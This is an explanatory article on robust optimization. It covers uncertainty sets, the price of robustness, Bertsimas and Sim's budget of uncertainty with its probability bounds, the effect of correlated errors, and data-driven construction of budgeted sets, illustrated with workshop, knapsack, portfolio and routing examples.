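# The price of robustness: sizing uncertainty sets in optimization, control and AI verification

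## Protecting a decision against a set of possible data

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems whose data are not known exactly. It specifies a set of values the data might take, called the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the best decision among those that stay acceptable for every value in the set. Ordinary optimization finds the best decision for a single list of values assumed to be true. Control engineers have reasoned in a similar way to robust optimization since the 1930s, when Bode and others worked out how much extra gain a feedback amplifier could take before it became unstable. The same reasoning is now used in electricity scheduling, program verification, automated driving and proposals for keeping AI systems safe.

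The size of the set determines both how safe the decision is and how much performance is lost. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) give a rough rule for investors in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*: a portfolio that must withstand a larger set of returns has a lower expected return and a smaller chance of losing money.

### A workshop with two products

The simplest setting is a linear program, in which the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to choose. Suppose a workshop makes x units of product A and y units of product B each week. Each unit of A earns $300 and each unit of B earns $200. A unit of A takes 2 hours of machine time and 1 hour of labour, while a unit of B takes 1 hour of machine time and 2 hours of labour. The workshop has 60 hours of machine time and 60 hours of labour each week.

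- Maximize 3x + 2y
- Machine: 2x + y ≤ 60
- Labour: x + 2y ≤ 60
- x and y not negative

The inequalities are the *constraints*, and a plan that satisfies all of them is feasible. The numbers as written are the *nominal data*, and the program built on them is the *nominal problem*. Its best plan is 20 units of each product, which uses every available hour and earns 100.

Now suppose the hours are estimates. Both machine times and the labour time for B may be off by up to 20% in either direction, and the labour time for A by up to 5%. If each of the four numbers can vary within its interval independently of the others, the possible data form a *box* with one side per uncertain number. In the worst corner of this box, the nominal plan needs 72 machine hours and 69 labour hours, but the workshop has only 60 of each.

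The *robust counterpart* of the problem keeps the goal and requires each constraint to hold for every member of the uncertainty set. That is an infinite list of inequalities, one for each possible combination of times. But the quantities produced cannot be negative, so longer times always make a constraint harder to meet, and a plan that survives the longest times survives the rest. Two inequalities therefore replace the infinite list:

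- Machine: 2.4x + 1.2y ≤ 60
- Labour: 1.05x + 2.4y ≤ 60

The best plan is now 16 units of A and 18 of B, earning 84. This is 16 less than the nominal profit, and that difference is the *price of robustness*.

This way of protecting a linear program goes back to Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. Soyster replaced the fixed list of resources that each activity consumes with a convex set of possible lists. A plan is feasible only if total consumption stays inside the set of available resources for every combination of lists from these sets. The method also works when decision variables can be negative, though the worst value of a coefficient then depends on the sign of the variable it multiplies. If the coefficient aⱼ may err by up to δⱼ, the constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b becomes Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b. Replacing each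 |xⱼ| with a new variable that is at least as large as xⱼ and −xⱼ keeps the problem a linear program, which ordinary software can solve. If profit is uncertain, the modeller can maximize a new variable t and add the constraint that profit is at least t, which is then protected in the same way.

Nemirovski (2012) recalls in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* that optimizers ignored Soyster's idea for over two decades. They took it up again around 1997, and Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski of the Technion in Israel were among those who revived it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) stated the requirement for convex problems in general and noted that robust control uses the same notion of feasibility.

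The price of robustness compares the robust plan with a nominal value that the decision maker may never obtain. In an example from *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), a drug company can extract an active agent from either of two raw materials. One supplies the agent at $9,995 a gram and the other at $10,000, but the cheaper material's agent content varies by 2%, while the other's varies by 0.5%. The nominal plan uses only the cheaper material and projects a profit of $8,820. If that material contains 2% less agent than expected, the company has to make 2% less of the drug, and its profit drops by 21%, to $6,929. The robust plan uses only the steadier material and earns $8,295. Measured against the nominal profit, protection costs just under 6%, but when the cheaper material is 2% weak, the robust plan earns over $1,300 more than the nominal plan.

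### How fragile are ordinary solutions?

The workshop's tolerances are invented, so the example cannot show whether any of this matters in practice. For evidence, *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examines 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs that developers use to test their software. Many of the library's programs come from real applications.

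The library does not record which numbers are uncertain, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess from how the numbers looked. They explain in *Robust optimization* (2002) that they treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact, along with any inequality coefficient equal to a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. The remaining coefficients were numbers like −8.598819, which look like measurements of some device or process that nobody is likely to know to seven digits.

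They then took the nominal solution that a commercial solver reported for each problem and changed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, some constraint failed by more than 50% of its right-hand side, which is the available resource or the required amount. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, the failure exceeded 100% in 6 of those 13. The worst was PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables, where it reached 210,000%.

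One constraint of PILOT4 shows how such a small error can do so much damage. Its left-hand side must be at least 23.39. At the nominal solution, one positive term contributes about 104,958 and seven negative terms subtract about 104,935, which leaves almost exactly the required amount. The coefficient of the positive term is 1, which is presumably exact. The other seven coefficients are "ugly" numbers, and an error of 0.1% in each, all in the harmful direction, shifts the sum by about 105, or 450% of the requirement. Even when Ben-Tal and colleagues drew the errors independently and uniformly within 0.1%, the constraint failed half the time, and in 18% of the draws it failed by more than 150%. An optimizer tends to produce such solutions because it pushes a plan to the limit of its constraints, where any error in the wrong direction violates one.

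Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions that withstood errors of 0.1%, ten times the error that had made the nominal solutions fail. The objective did not worsen by more than 1% in any problem, and Soyster's box and an ellipsoidal set gave similar results. When protection affects the objective this slightly, there is little reason to look for a smaller set.

This result may not carry over to other problems. Most of the 90 nominal solutions did not fail on this scale, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski say that robustness sacrifices little only if the level of uncertainty is not too large. A tolerance of 0.1% is much smaller than the error in a forecast of electricity demand or in a guess about another driver's intentions. In the workshop, where most tolerances were 20%, protecting against the whole box reduced profit by 16%. The 0.1% figure was also a judgement about how many digits to trust,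 since no one had taken measurements at the original factories.

### Soundness, coverage and price

A robust guarantee raises three separate questions: whether the conclusion holds for every member of the uncertainty set, whether the set contains the real data, and how much performance is lost in exchange for this protection.

*Soundness* concerns the members of the set. A method is sound if everything it certifies as safe is safe under the stated assumptions. We can check this for the workshop by arithmetic, because 2.4 × 16 + 1.2 × 18 = 60 and no other combination of times in the box uses more machine time.

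*Coverage* is whether the true data lie inside the set or, where the data are random, the probability that they do. Mathematics alone cannot settle this, because it depends on the real data. Ben-Tal and colleagues account for this limit in one of the subject's basic assumptions, which states that decision makers are responsible for the consequences of a decision only when the actual data fall within the set they specified beforehand.

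In stochastic optimization, the modeller instead assigns the data a probability distribution and accepts a small chance that a constraint will fail. Where the distribution is known and the decision recurs many times, as in a call centre, this can be less conservative than guarding against a whole set of possible data. For a problem like PILOT4, Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that a distribution makes sense. The true coefficients are fixed numbers that somebody measured imperfectly. The most one can defend is an interval around each, and even that assumes nothing unusual happened during the measurement.

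Suppose the workshop's owner finds a profit of 84 too low and halves all the tolerances. The table compares the resulting plan with the other two and shows the hours each plan would need if the times took their worst values in the original box.

| Protection | Units of A and B | Profit | Machine hours in the worst corner of the full box | Labour hours in the same corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 and 20 | 100 | 72 | 69 |
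| Half tolerances | 17.8 and 19.0 | 91.3 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Full tolerances | 16 and 18 | 84 | 60 | 60 |

Halving the tolerances cuts the price of robustness from 16 to 8.7. The new plan's guarantee is as sound as the old one's, because the plan satisfies both constraints for every member of the smaller box. The same holds for any smaller set. A conclusion true of every member of a set is also true of every member of a subset, and a plan recomputed for the subset is feasible there by construction. The price cannot rise, because the subset imposes fewer requirements, but coverage can change. If the true times lie in the strip between the two boxes, the proof is still valid but does not apply to the real workshop. If they never do, the owner gains the extra profit without losing any protection the workshop needed. Telling which case applies requires knowledge of the machines and the workers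 that the calculation does not provide.

If the data fall outside the set, the plan is no longer guaranteed to work, but it may still do so. Suppose A actually takes 2.6 machine hours, more than even the full box allows. The plan of 16 and 18 still fits if B takes its nominal hour, using 59.6 hours, but overruns to 63.2 if B takes 1.2 hours. A decision can therefore work more often than the set's coverage suggests. Ben-Tal and colleagues also describe a stricter form of the robust counterpart for data that may fall outside the set. It limits how much a constraint may be violated, in proportion to the data's distance from the set.

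Shrinking the uncertainty set does not always save money. Suppose two depots must each stock enough for their own town before demand is known, and either town may need up to one truckload. The planner then learns that the towns together never need more than one truckload. This eliminates half of the possible pairs of demands, but each depot must still hold a full truckload because its town might be the one that needs it. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove the general rule: when all decisions come before the data, the robust counterpart treats each constraint separately, so links between the data of different constraints make no difference. A limit on how much can go wrong at once lowers the price of robustness when the uncertain numbers it links appear in the same constraint, or when some decisions can wait until part of the data is known.

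*Conservatism* is protection beyond what reality requires. It reduces performance or rules out actions that would have been safe, and it can come from an oversized uncertainty set or a coarse calculation. Outside linear programming, the exact robust counterpart is often too hard to compute, so optimizers solve an easier problem whose solutions are all feasible for the exact one. This substitute may reject good decisions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measure the loss with a "level of conservativeness" α. Any decision that the substitute rejects would fail the exact test if the errors were α times as large. For convex quadratic constraints with a box of errors, they show that α is at most π/2 (about 1.57). A loss of this size matters little if the modeller knows the size of the errors only roughly.

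Enough conservatism makes a guarantee useless, even though it is still true. If the workshop's owner knew only that production times were not negative, the only plan safe against every possibility would be to make nothing. A numerical guarantee too loose to justify any useful action is called a *vacuous bound*. An example is "the probability of harm is at most 1", which is true of any machine.

The box is conservative because it protects against every number taking its worst value at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measured the effect on an antenna made of 40 rings, which should respond as little as possible from unwanted directions. With perfect components, the nominal design had an unwanted response level of 0.018. With random errors of 0.1% in the components, the level in 100 simulated antennas ranged from 97 to 536, which made the design worthless. A design protected by the box stayed near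 0.11, and one protected by an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners of the box, stayed near 0.065. The ellipsoid gives the better antenna because independent random errors hardly ever all reach their most harmful values together. Unlike the box, it requires the modeller to have strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that large ones are very rare.

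## Bertsimas and Sim's budget in three test problems

An ellipsoid turns a linear program into a nonlinear one, which is harder to solve, especially when some decisions must be whole numbers. In *The Price of Robustness* (2001, final version 2004), Bertsimas and Sim looked for a smaller set that would keep the program linear. They limit how many coefficients in a constraint may take their worst values at once. This limit is the *budget of uncertainty*, written Γ (capital gamma). According to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026), the budgeted set is one of the most popular uncertainty sets in practice.

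Each constraint in the workshop contains two uncertain times. A budget of 0 gives the nominal problem, and a budget of 2 gives the box. A budget of 1 protects each constraint against either time reaching its worst value while the other stays at its estimate. The best plan then makes about 17.6 units of each product and earns 88.2, compared with 84 for the box and 100 with no protection.

The modeller can choose a different Γ for each constraint, and Γ need not be a whole number. With Γ = 2.5, two coefficients may take their worst values and a third may move halfway to its worst value.

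### Keeping the program linear

In the constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, each uncertain coefficient aⱼ may err by up to âⱼ in either direction, which adds at most dⱼ = âⱼ|xⱼ| to the left-hand side for a given plan x. If there are five such coefficients, with deviations dⱼ of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the plan needs a reserve of 15 units of b to withstand the whole box. A budget of Γ = 2.5 requires only 5 + 4 + ½ × 3 = 10.5. Bertsimas and Sim call this reserve the *protection function*, β(x, Γ), and a plan is robust if Σ aⱼxⱼ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b.

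This formula is awkward to optimize, because the plan determines which deviations are largest, and the plan is still unknown. One could write a separate inequality for every possible selection of coefficients, but with 200 coefficients and a budget of 34 there would be more than 10³⁸ of them. Bertsimas and Sim start instead by writing the reserve as the optimal value of a small linear program. In it, uⱼ is the share of its maximum error that coefficient j takes:

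- Maximize Σ dⱼuⱼ
- Σ uⱼ ≤ Γ
- 0 ≤ uⱼ ≤ 1 for every j

The best choice is to allocate the budget to the largest deviations first, so u = (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), which gives 10.5 again. The guarantee also covers cases where more than three coefficients are wrong. For example, all five may be off by half their maximum, since the shares then add up to 2.5. This uses only 7.5 of the reserve.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program that uses the same numbers and, when a solution exists, has the same optimal value. The dual of this one is:

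- Minimize Γz + Σ pⱼ
- z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every j
- z and every pⱼ not negative

The total is z multiplied by the budget, plus the sum of the pⱼ, where pⱼ is any amount by which deviation j exceeds z. In the example, the total is smallest at z = 3, where p = (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the total is 2.5 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 10.5. Setting z to 2 or 4 gives a total of 11.

The dual helps because it is a minimization. Any z and pⱼ that satisfy its inequalities give a total at least as large as the true reserve. A plan that leaves room for this total therefore leaves room for the true reserve too, and the solver can choose the plan and the prices together:

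- Maximize Σ cⱼxⱼ
- Σ aⱼxⱼ + Γz + Σ pⱼ ≤ b
- z + pⱼ ≥ âⱼyⱼ for every uncertain coefficient
- −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ for every j
- z, every pⱼ and every yⱼ not negative

Every line is linear. Each constraint of the original problem gets its own Γ and z, and each uncertain coefficient gets its own pⱼ. If some variables in the nominal problem must be whole numbers, the robust counterpart is the same type of problem, and the same software can solve it.

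The price z is also the rate at which the reserve grows with the budget Γ. In the example, raising Γ from 2.5 to 2.6 increases the reserve by 0.3. Bertsimas and Sim show that, except in degenerate cases, the objective falls as Γ increases, at a rate of z times the value of one more unit of b.

### How often a constraint can fail

The constraint holds as long as the errors stay within the budget. Bertsimas and Sim also bound the probability that it fails when the errors may exceed the budget. For this bound, they assume that the errors are independent and that each stays within its interval and is distributed symmetrically around zero. The modeller does not need to know the shapes of the distributions.

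Let ηⱼ be the error in coefficient j divided by its maximum, so that it lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the constraint can fail only if η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + ⅔η₄ + ⅓η₅ exceeds 2.5. More generally, a failure requires a weighted sum of the n scaled errors to reach Γ, and no weight is greater than 1. A standard argument about sums of independent variables shows that the probability of this is at most

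exp(−Γ² / 2n).

For n = 5 and Γ = 2.5, this bound is 0.54. It is simple but loose, so Bertsimas and Sim derive a tighter one for budgets of at least 1. Let ν = (Γ + n)/2, let ⌊ν⌋ be ν rounded down, and let μ = ν − ⌊ν⌋. The probability of failure is then at most

B(n, Γ) = [(1 − μ) C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + C(n, ⌊ν⌋ + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. In the example, ν = 3.75, so the bound is (0.25 × 10 + 5 + 1)/32, or 0.27.

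When Γ is a whole number and Γ + n is even, the formula gives the probability of at least (n + Γ)/2 heads in n coin tosses. The errors reach the limit of the reserve with exactly this probability if all the deviations are equal and each coefficient takes its highest or lowest value with equal probability, so no smaller bound can hold for every plan and every symmetric distribution.

For a particular plan, the true probability may be much lower. Suppose each of the five coefficients independently takes one of its two extremes with equal probability, and the plan leaves 10.5 units in reserve. The constraint then fails in only 3 of the 32 outcomes, or 9.4% of the time. *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) gives the bound exp(−r² / 2Σdⱼ²), where r is the finished plan's reserve. Here the bound is 0.37, which is tighter than the simple exponential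 bound but looser than B. It requires the errors to average zero but not to be symmetric. Because it depends on the finished plan, it is useful for checking a solution but not for choosing Γ beforehand.

The constraint can hold even when the true data lie outside the uncertainty set, so these probabilities do not measure coverage. In the coin-toss case, every coefficient is always at an extreme, so the sizes of the scaled errors add up to 5 and the true data never lie in a set with a budget of 2.5. Coverage is zero, yet the constraint holds more than 90% of the time because some errors increase the left-hand side while others reduce it, and the reserve only has to absorb the difference.

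The table shows the budget that keeps the probability of failure below 1%, as Bertsimas and Sim calculated it from each bound.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from the tight bound | Γ as a share of the coefficients | Γ from the exponential bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% | 30.3 |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% | 42.9 |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% | 135.7 |

With five coefficients, the budget must cover all of them. Five coins all land heads 3.1% of the time, so the modeller cannot ignore the case where all five coefficients take their worst values. With 2,000 coefficients, protecting against 105 of them is enough.

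The budget grows with the square root of n because the variances of independent errors add. Each scaled error has a variance of at most 1, so the sum of n of them has a standard deviation of at most √n, while the worst possible sum is n. For large n, the tight bound is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 with a probability of 1%, so a 1% bound requires Γ ≈ 1 + 2.33√n. Ten times as many coefficients therefore need a budget only about three times as large.

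The table gives budgets as shares of the coefficients, not of the box's reserve. A budget covers the largest deviations first, so when deviations are unequal, its share of the reserve is larger than its share of the coefficients. In the example with five coefficients, a budget for half of them requires 70% of the box's reserve.

### Budgets and ellipsoids

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had already shown, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, that an ellipsoidal set leads to a conic quadratic program, a convex problem that is harder to solve than a linear program but still manageable. In its simplest form, the ellipsoid requires a reserve of Ω√(Σdⱼ²), where the modeller chooses Ω. If the errors are independent, symmetric and bounded, the constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2).

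This equals the budget's exponential bound when Ω = Γ/√n. In the example, Ω is then 1.12 and the ellipsoid requires a reserve of 8.3, less than the budget's 10.5. But the comparison depends on which bound is used. The budget's tight bound is 0.27, and the ellipsoid needs a reserve of 12.1 to get the same figure from its own formula.

Bertsimas and Sim compared the two sets more generally, using the exponential bounds. In the case most favourable to the ellipsoid, its reserve is smaller than the budget's by a factor that grows with the fourth root of n and is about 2.2 for 200 coefficients and a 1% bound. When one deviation is much larger than the rest, the budget's reserve can be smaller by a factor of up to 3.2 at the same 1% level, because the simple ellipsoid reserves more than that coefficient's error could require. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's full version avoids this excess by combining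 the ellipsoid with the box. When the deviations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both reserves grow at the same rate. Bertsimas and Sim considered the comparison inconclusive and thought tests on real problems should decide it.

The budget's clearer advantage is in problems with whole-number or yes-or-no decisions. Goldberg and Shabtay (2026), in *A Parameterized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty*, note that ellipsoidal sets usually make such problems intractable, while many that are easy to solve stay easy under a budget. They study an exception, in which a single machine must process a list of jobs with due dates so that as few as possible finish late. A fast algorithm from 1968 solves this problem when the processing times are known. Goldberg and Shabtay prove that it is NP-hard, even with only two different due dates, when up to Γ jobs may overrun and the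 planner must promise in advance which jobs will finish on time. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

### A cargo hold, a portfolio and PILOT4

Bertsimas and Sim's first test was a knapsack problem, which they describe as loading a cargo with goods of uncertain weight under a strict weight limit. They generated 200 items with nominal weights between 20 and 29 and values between 16 and 77, and set the limit at 4,000. Each item's true weight could differ from its nominal weight by up to 10%, and each item was either loaded whole or left behind.

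Without protection, the best load was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this by 5.5%, to 5,283. With a budget of Γ = 36.8, the load lost only 1.54% of its unprotected value, and the tight bound on the probability of overloading was 0.57%. With a budget of 59.4, the load lost 2.43%, and the bound fell to about 2 in 100,000. Each problem took between 0.05 and 50 seconds to solve on a desktop computer of the time.

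The saving comes from the square-root rule. Full protection reserves about 364 of the 4,000 units of capacity in case every loaded item is 10% too heavy. No item can exceed its nominal weight by more than 2.9 units, so a budget of 36.8 reserves at most 107. Even full protection causes only a modest loss of value, because the optimizer leaves out the items with the least value for their weight.

The second test was a portfolio problem that Bertsimas and Sim took from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. An investor divides a sum among 150 stocks whose returns are independent. The safest stock is expected to multiply the money by 1.150, plus or minus 0.024, and the riskiest by 1.200, plus or minus 0.29. The optimizer maximizes the return that the portfolio is guaranteed to reach if the errors stay within the budget. Bertsimas and Sim then ran 10,000 simulations in which each stock returned either its highest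 or its lowest value, with equal probability.

| Γ | Expected return | Lowest simulated return | Highest simulated return | Bound on the chance of missing the promised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.911 | 1.489 | 53% |
| 10 | 1.178 | 1.108 | 1.262 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 | 6% |
| 40 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 | 0.07% |
| 45 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 1.174 | 0.02% |

With no protection, the investor puts everything into the riskiest stock. As Γ rises to 17, the optimizer spreads the money over more stocks, until it holds all 150 in inverse proportion to their risk. Between 17 and 41 the portfolio stays the same, but the promised return falls from about 1.147 at Γ = 20 to 1.127 at Γ = 40. The bound drops from 6% to 0.07% over this range because the investor expects less from the same stocks.

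With a budget above 41, the optimal portfolio holds only the safest stock, as it would with the box. This raises the lowest return by only 0.002 and lowers the expected return by 0.018. The standard deviation nearly doubles, from 0.013 to 0.024. Diversification protects an investor only if some stocks do well when others do badly, but in the box's worst case they all do badly together.

The third test used PILOT4, the NETLIB problem whose nominal solution had failed badly in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's study. Bertsimas and Sim gave the "ugly" coefficients in its inequalities a tolerance of 2%, twenty times the 0.1% that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had protected against. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Accepting a failure probability of up to 2.3% in each constraint reduced the loss only to 6.90%. Even with a bound of 50%, the loss was 3.68%.

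Bertsimas and Sim explain this by the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. No constraint has more than 29, and 21 of the 93 constraints with uncertain data have just one. With 29 coefficients, the square-root rule gives a budget of about 13.5, nearly half of them, for a 1% probability of failure. With one coefficient, no other errors can offset its error, so the modeller either protects it fully or leaves it exposed. Reducing the probability of failure to about 1 in 10,000 worsens the objective by 2% in the knapsack problem and 7% in PILOT4.

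Unequal deviations probably make this worse. A bound of 50% corresponds roughly to Γ = 1, so protecting each constraint against one bad coefficient already accounts for more than half of the full price of robustness. Some of this comes from the 21 constraints with only one uncertain coefficient. The rest suggests that a single term contributes much of the possible error in many of the other constraints.

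The probability bounds apply to one constraint at a time, which is a limitation in PILOT4, where 72 constraints have 11 or more uncertain coefficients. If each may fail with probability 2.3%, the probabilities add up to more than 1, which gives no useful bound on the chance that at least one constraint fails. At 0.135% each, the total is about 10%, but this level of protection worsens the objective by 7.05%, almost as much as full protection. This does not matter for the knapsack and portfolio problems, which each have only one uncertain constraint.

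### When the errors share a cause

All three tests assume that the errors are independent. Bertsimas and colleagues call this "an admittedly strong assumption", and the savings depend on it.

Suppose a single cause moves all five coefficients in the example together, either to their most harmful values or to their least harmful ones, with equal chance. Each error is still symmetric and bounded, but the errors sum to either 15 or −15, so a plan with exactly 10.5 units in reserve fails half the time. A larger budget does not lower this probability until the reserve covers all 15 units. With Γ = 4.9 the reserve is 14.9, and the plan still fails half the time, though by a smaller margin. If the errors were independent, the tight bound on the probability of failure for this budget would be 3.9%. For any number of coefficients, one shared cause of this kind breaks a tight constraint with probability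 ½ if the reserve is smaller than the sum of the deviations.

A shared cause can raise the failure rate well above the intended limit even if it explains only a small part of each error. With 200 coefficients that have equal deviations, a budget of 33.9 limits the probability of failure to 1% if the errors are independent. If a tenth of each error instead comes from a shared coin toss and the rest from a separate toss for each coefficient, a tight constraint fails about 7% of the time. The failure rate rises to about 34% when the shared fraction is a fifth, and to 50% when it is a half. The separate parts mostly cancel, but the shared parts add up in proportion to the number of coefficients, n, and soon exceed a reserve that grows with √n.

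Such a cause could arise in the cargo example if one scale weighed all the goods. A load with Γ = 36.8 reserves at most 107 of the 4,000 units, so a hold packed to its protected limit would be overloaded if the scale read 3% too low. In the portfolio example, a market crash could push every stock to its lowest return at once. The diversified portfolio would then return about 1.014, far below anything in the 10,000 simulations, while the box's single stock would still return 1.127. Power systems face the same danger, and in the British power cut of 2019 several generators failed within moments of each other.

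The guarantee still holds for errors within the budget, but a shared cause can push the real errors outside it and remove the cancellation that made such errors harmless. One response is to stop assuming independence and accept a weaker bound on the probability of failure. Bertsimas and colleagues derive one that allows any dependence between errors. For a budgeted set, the bound is exp(−Γ² / 2n²), which is 0.99 for 200 coefficients and Γ = 33.9. It falls only to 0.61 even when Γ = n and failure is impossible, so it cannot justify a small budget.

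Bertsimas and Sim had a more useful answer in their original paper, which was to apply the budget to the causes of the errors. They write each coefficient as

ãⱼ = aⱼ + Σₖ ηₖgₖⱼ,

where ηₖ is the state of cause k, between −1 and 1, and gₖⱼ is the effect of cause k on coefficient j. The causes must be independent and symmetric, but one cause may affect every coefficient. For a given plan, cause k can add at most |Σⱼ gₖⱼxⱼ| to the left-hand side. The plan then keeps enough in reserve for the Γ causes with the largest effects. The robust problem is still linear, and the tight bound still applies, with n now standing for the number of causes.

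If one cause drives all five coefficients in the example, n is 1 and the required reserve is 15, the same as for the box. Now suppose there are 200 coefficients of deviation 1, and half of each deviation comes from a shared cause. There are then 201 causes, of which the shared one can add 100 and each of the others 0.5. A budget of 34 gives a bound of about 1% and requires a reserve of about 116. This is more than three times the 33.9 that seemed sufficient under independence, but well below the 200 that the box requires. Hedging can also reduce the required reserve. When a cause makes some terms larger and others smaller, their effects partly cancel within |Σⱼ gₖⱼxⱼ|, whereas the ordinary budget counts them separately.

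To use this model, the modeller must know the causes and how strongly each affects every coefficient. Bertsimas and Sim's example is a portfolio in which a regression model predicts the returns from a few common factors. An investor with a long record of prices can estimate these effects, but other settings may lack a comparable record. The model also assumes that the causes are independent of each other, as the original model assumed of the coefficients. If the modeller leaves out a cause that affects many coefficients, the calculated bound can be as wrong as it was in the shared coin toss. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) instead derives budgeted sets from recorded scenarios, which can reflect a shared cause only if it affected those scenarios.

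Goldberg, Poss and Shtern (2025), in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets*, note that data are often too scarce to estimate correlations reliably. An expert may still know that two quantities, such as the delays on neighbouring stretches of road or the readings of nearby climate sensors, cannot differ by much. Their set keeps the interval for each quantity and limits the difference between related ones. In their experiments, it performed about as well as an ellipsoid and took much less time to compute.

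Unlike a budget, this set excludes cases where one road is blocked and the next is clear, but keeps those where all the roads are slow together. That makes it a safer choice when a shared cause is the main worry, but it may save less. If higher values are always harmful and all the quantities can reach their upper limits without breaking the limits on their differences, the worst case and the price of robustness are the same as for the box.

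## Setting the size of the set from data

Bertsimas and Sim chose the intervals in their tests without measuring anything, and a budget Γ from their formulas is reliable only if the intervals are. A planner with a year of travel times or sales figures would rather estimate both the intervals and Γ from those records.

### Fitting a budget to recorded scenarios

Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng write in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that researchers have studied budgeted sets for well over 20 years but still largely do not know how to construct them "in a principled way from data". Sturt (2026) calls the construction of uncertainty sets from data a "relatively mature discipline" in *The Value of Human Expertise*. The two statements are compatible because Sturt means sets of every shape, and most of the statistical methods do not produce a budget.

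Fairbrother and colleagues consider problems such as finding the cheapest route, where the costs are uncertain but never negative. The record is a list of scenarios, each giving all the costs observed at one time. A planner could protect against this list directly, but then even the shortest-route problem becomes NP-hard. With a budgeted set it stays easy, so they replace the list with a budgeted set and calculate how much the replacement can cost. The calculation uses two scaling factors:

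- α is the smallest number for which every member of the budgeted set is at most α times some weighted average of the recorded scenarios, cost by cost. It is large if the set extends far beyond the record.
- β is the smallest number for which every recorded scenario is at most β times some member of the budgeted set. It is large if the record extends far beyond the set.

The planner chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over the budgeted set. This plan's worst cost in the record is at most β times its worst cost in the set. Its worst cost in the set is no higher than that of the plan that is best for the record, which is at most α times the best plan's worst cost in the record. The chosen plan's worst recorded cost is therefore at most αβ times the lowest that any plan could achieve. In an example with α = 1.18 and β = 1.32, this factor is about 1.56. The factor depends only on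 the data, so the planner can reuse the set for other problems.

The simplest construction, the "outer heuristic", lets each cost range from its lowest to its highest recorded value and picks the smallest Γ that includes every scenario. Suppose the record covers three roads on two days. On the first day, roads 1 and 2 each have an hour's delay, and on the second day only road 3 does. The outer heuristic allows each road up to an hour's delay and sets Γ = 2, which gives a factor αβ of 2. The resulting set also includes delays on roads 1 and 3 together, which never happened. A better set starts with half an hour's delay on roads 1 and 2, allows up to another hour on any road, and sets Γ = 1, which lowers the factor to 1.5.

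Finding the best set is difficult because computing α is NP-hard unless the budget or the number of scenarios is fixed, although computing β takes only one small linear program per scenario. Fairbrother and colleagues ran their exact method on only three coefficients and up to 40 scenarios, and even then it did not always finish within two hours. The outer heuristic gave only slightly weaker guarantees and took negligible time. With 100 coefficients, the heuristic finished within 21 seconds, and a more elaborate search that took about 400 seconds improved the guarantee by less than 0.5%. The methods ranked similarly in tests with travel times on 1,318 Chicago road segments.

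The plans were usually much better than their guarantees. In 500 random data sets they were close to optimal, and many were exactly optimal even though αβ was above 1. The correlation between the guarantee and the plan's actual performance was 0.33, so comparing values of αβ gives a planner little help in choosing between two uncertainty sets.

The guarantee also applies only to the recorded scenarios. It holds whether the record covers two days or a thousand, but after two days it does not limit how badly a plan could perform on a third day when all three roads are slow. The experiments do not show how plans perform on new scenarios, because they tested each plan on the scenarios used to build its set.

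For *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems*, Dokka and Goerigk (2017) recorded Chicago traffic every 15 minutes for one day. They built six kinds of set from every second observation and compared the resulting routes on all the observations. Budgeted sets gave a poor trade-off between average and worst travel times, and Dokka and Goerigk advise against them for this problem. Simply shrinking the intervals worked better, and ellipsoids performed very well overall, perhaps because they used the recorded correlations between roads. The evidence comes from a single day, and each observation they held back was only 15 minutes from one they had used.

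An uncertainty set of the wrong shape can be worse than none. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a solution computed with a budgeted set is less robust, when measured against a different uncertainty set, than one found by optimizing the average over the data.

### When a larger budget changes nothing

Dokka and Goerigk tried budgets Γ from 5 to 100 on a network of 1,308 road segments, but a route uses only some of them. Once Γ reaches the number of segments on the route, it covers a delay on all of them, and raising it further has no effect.

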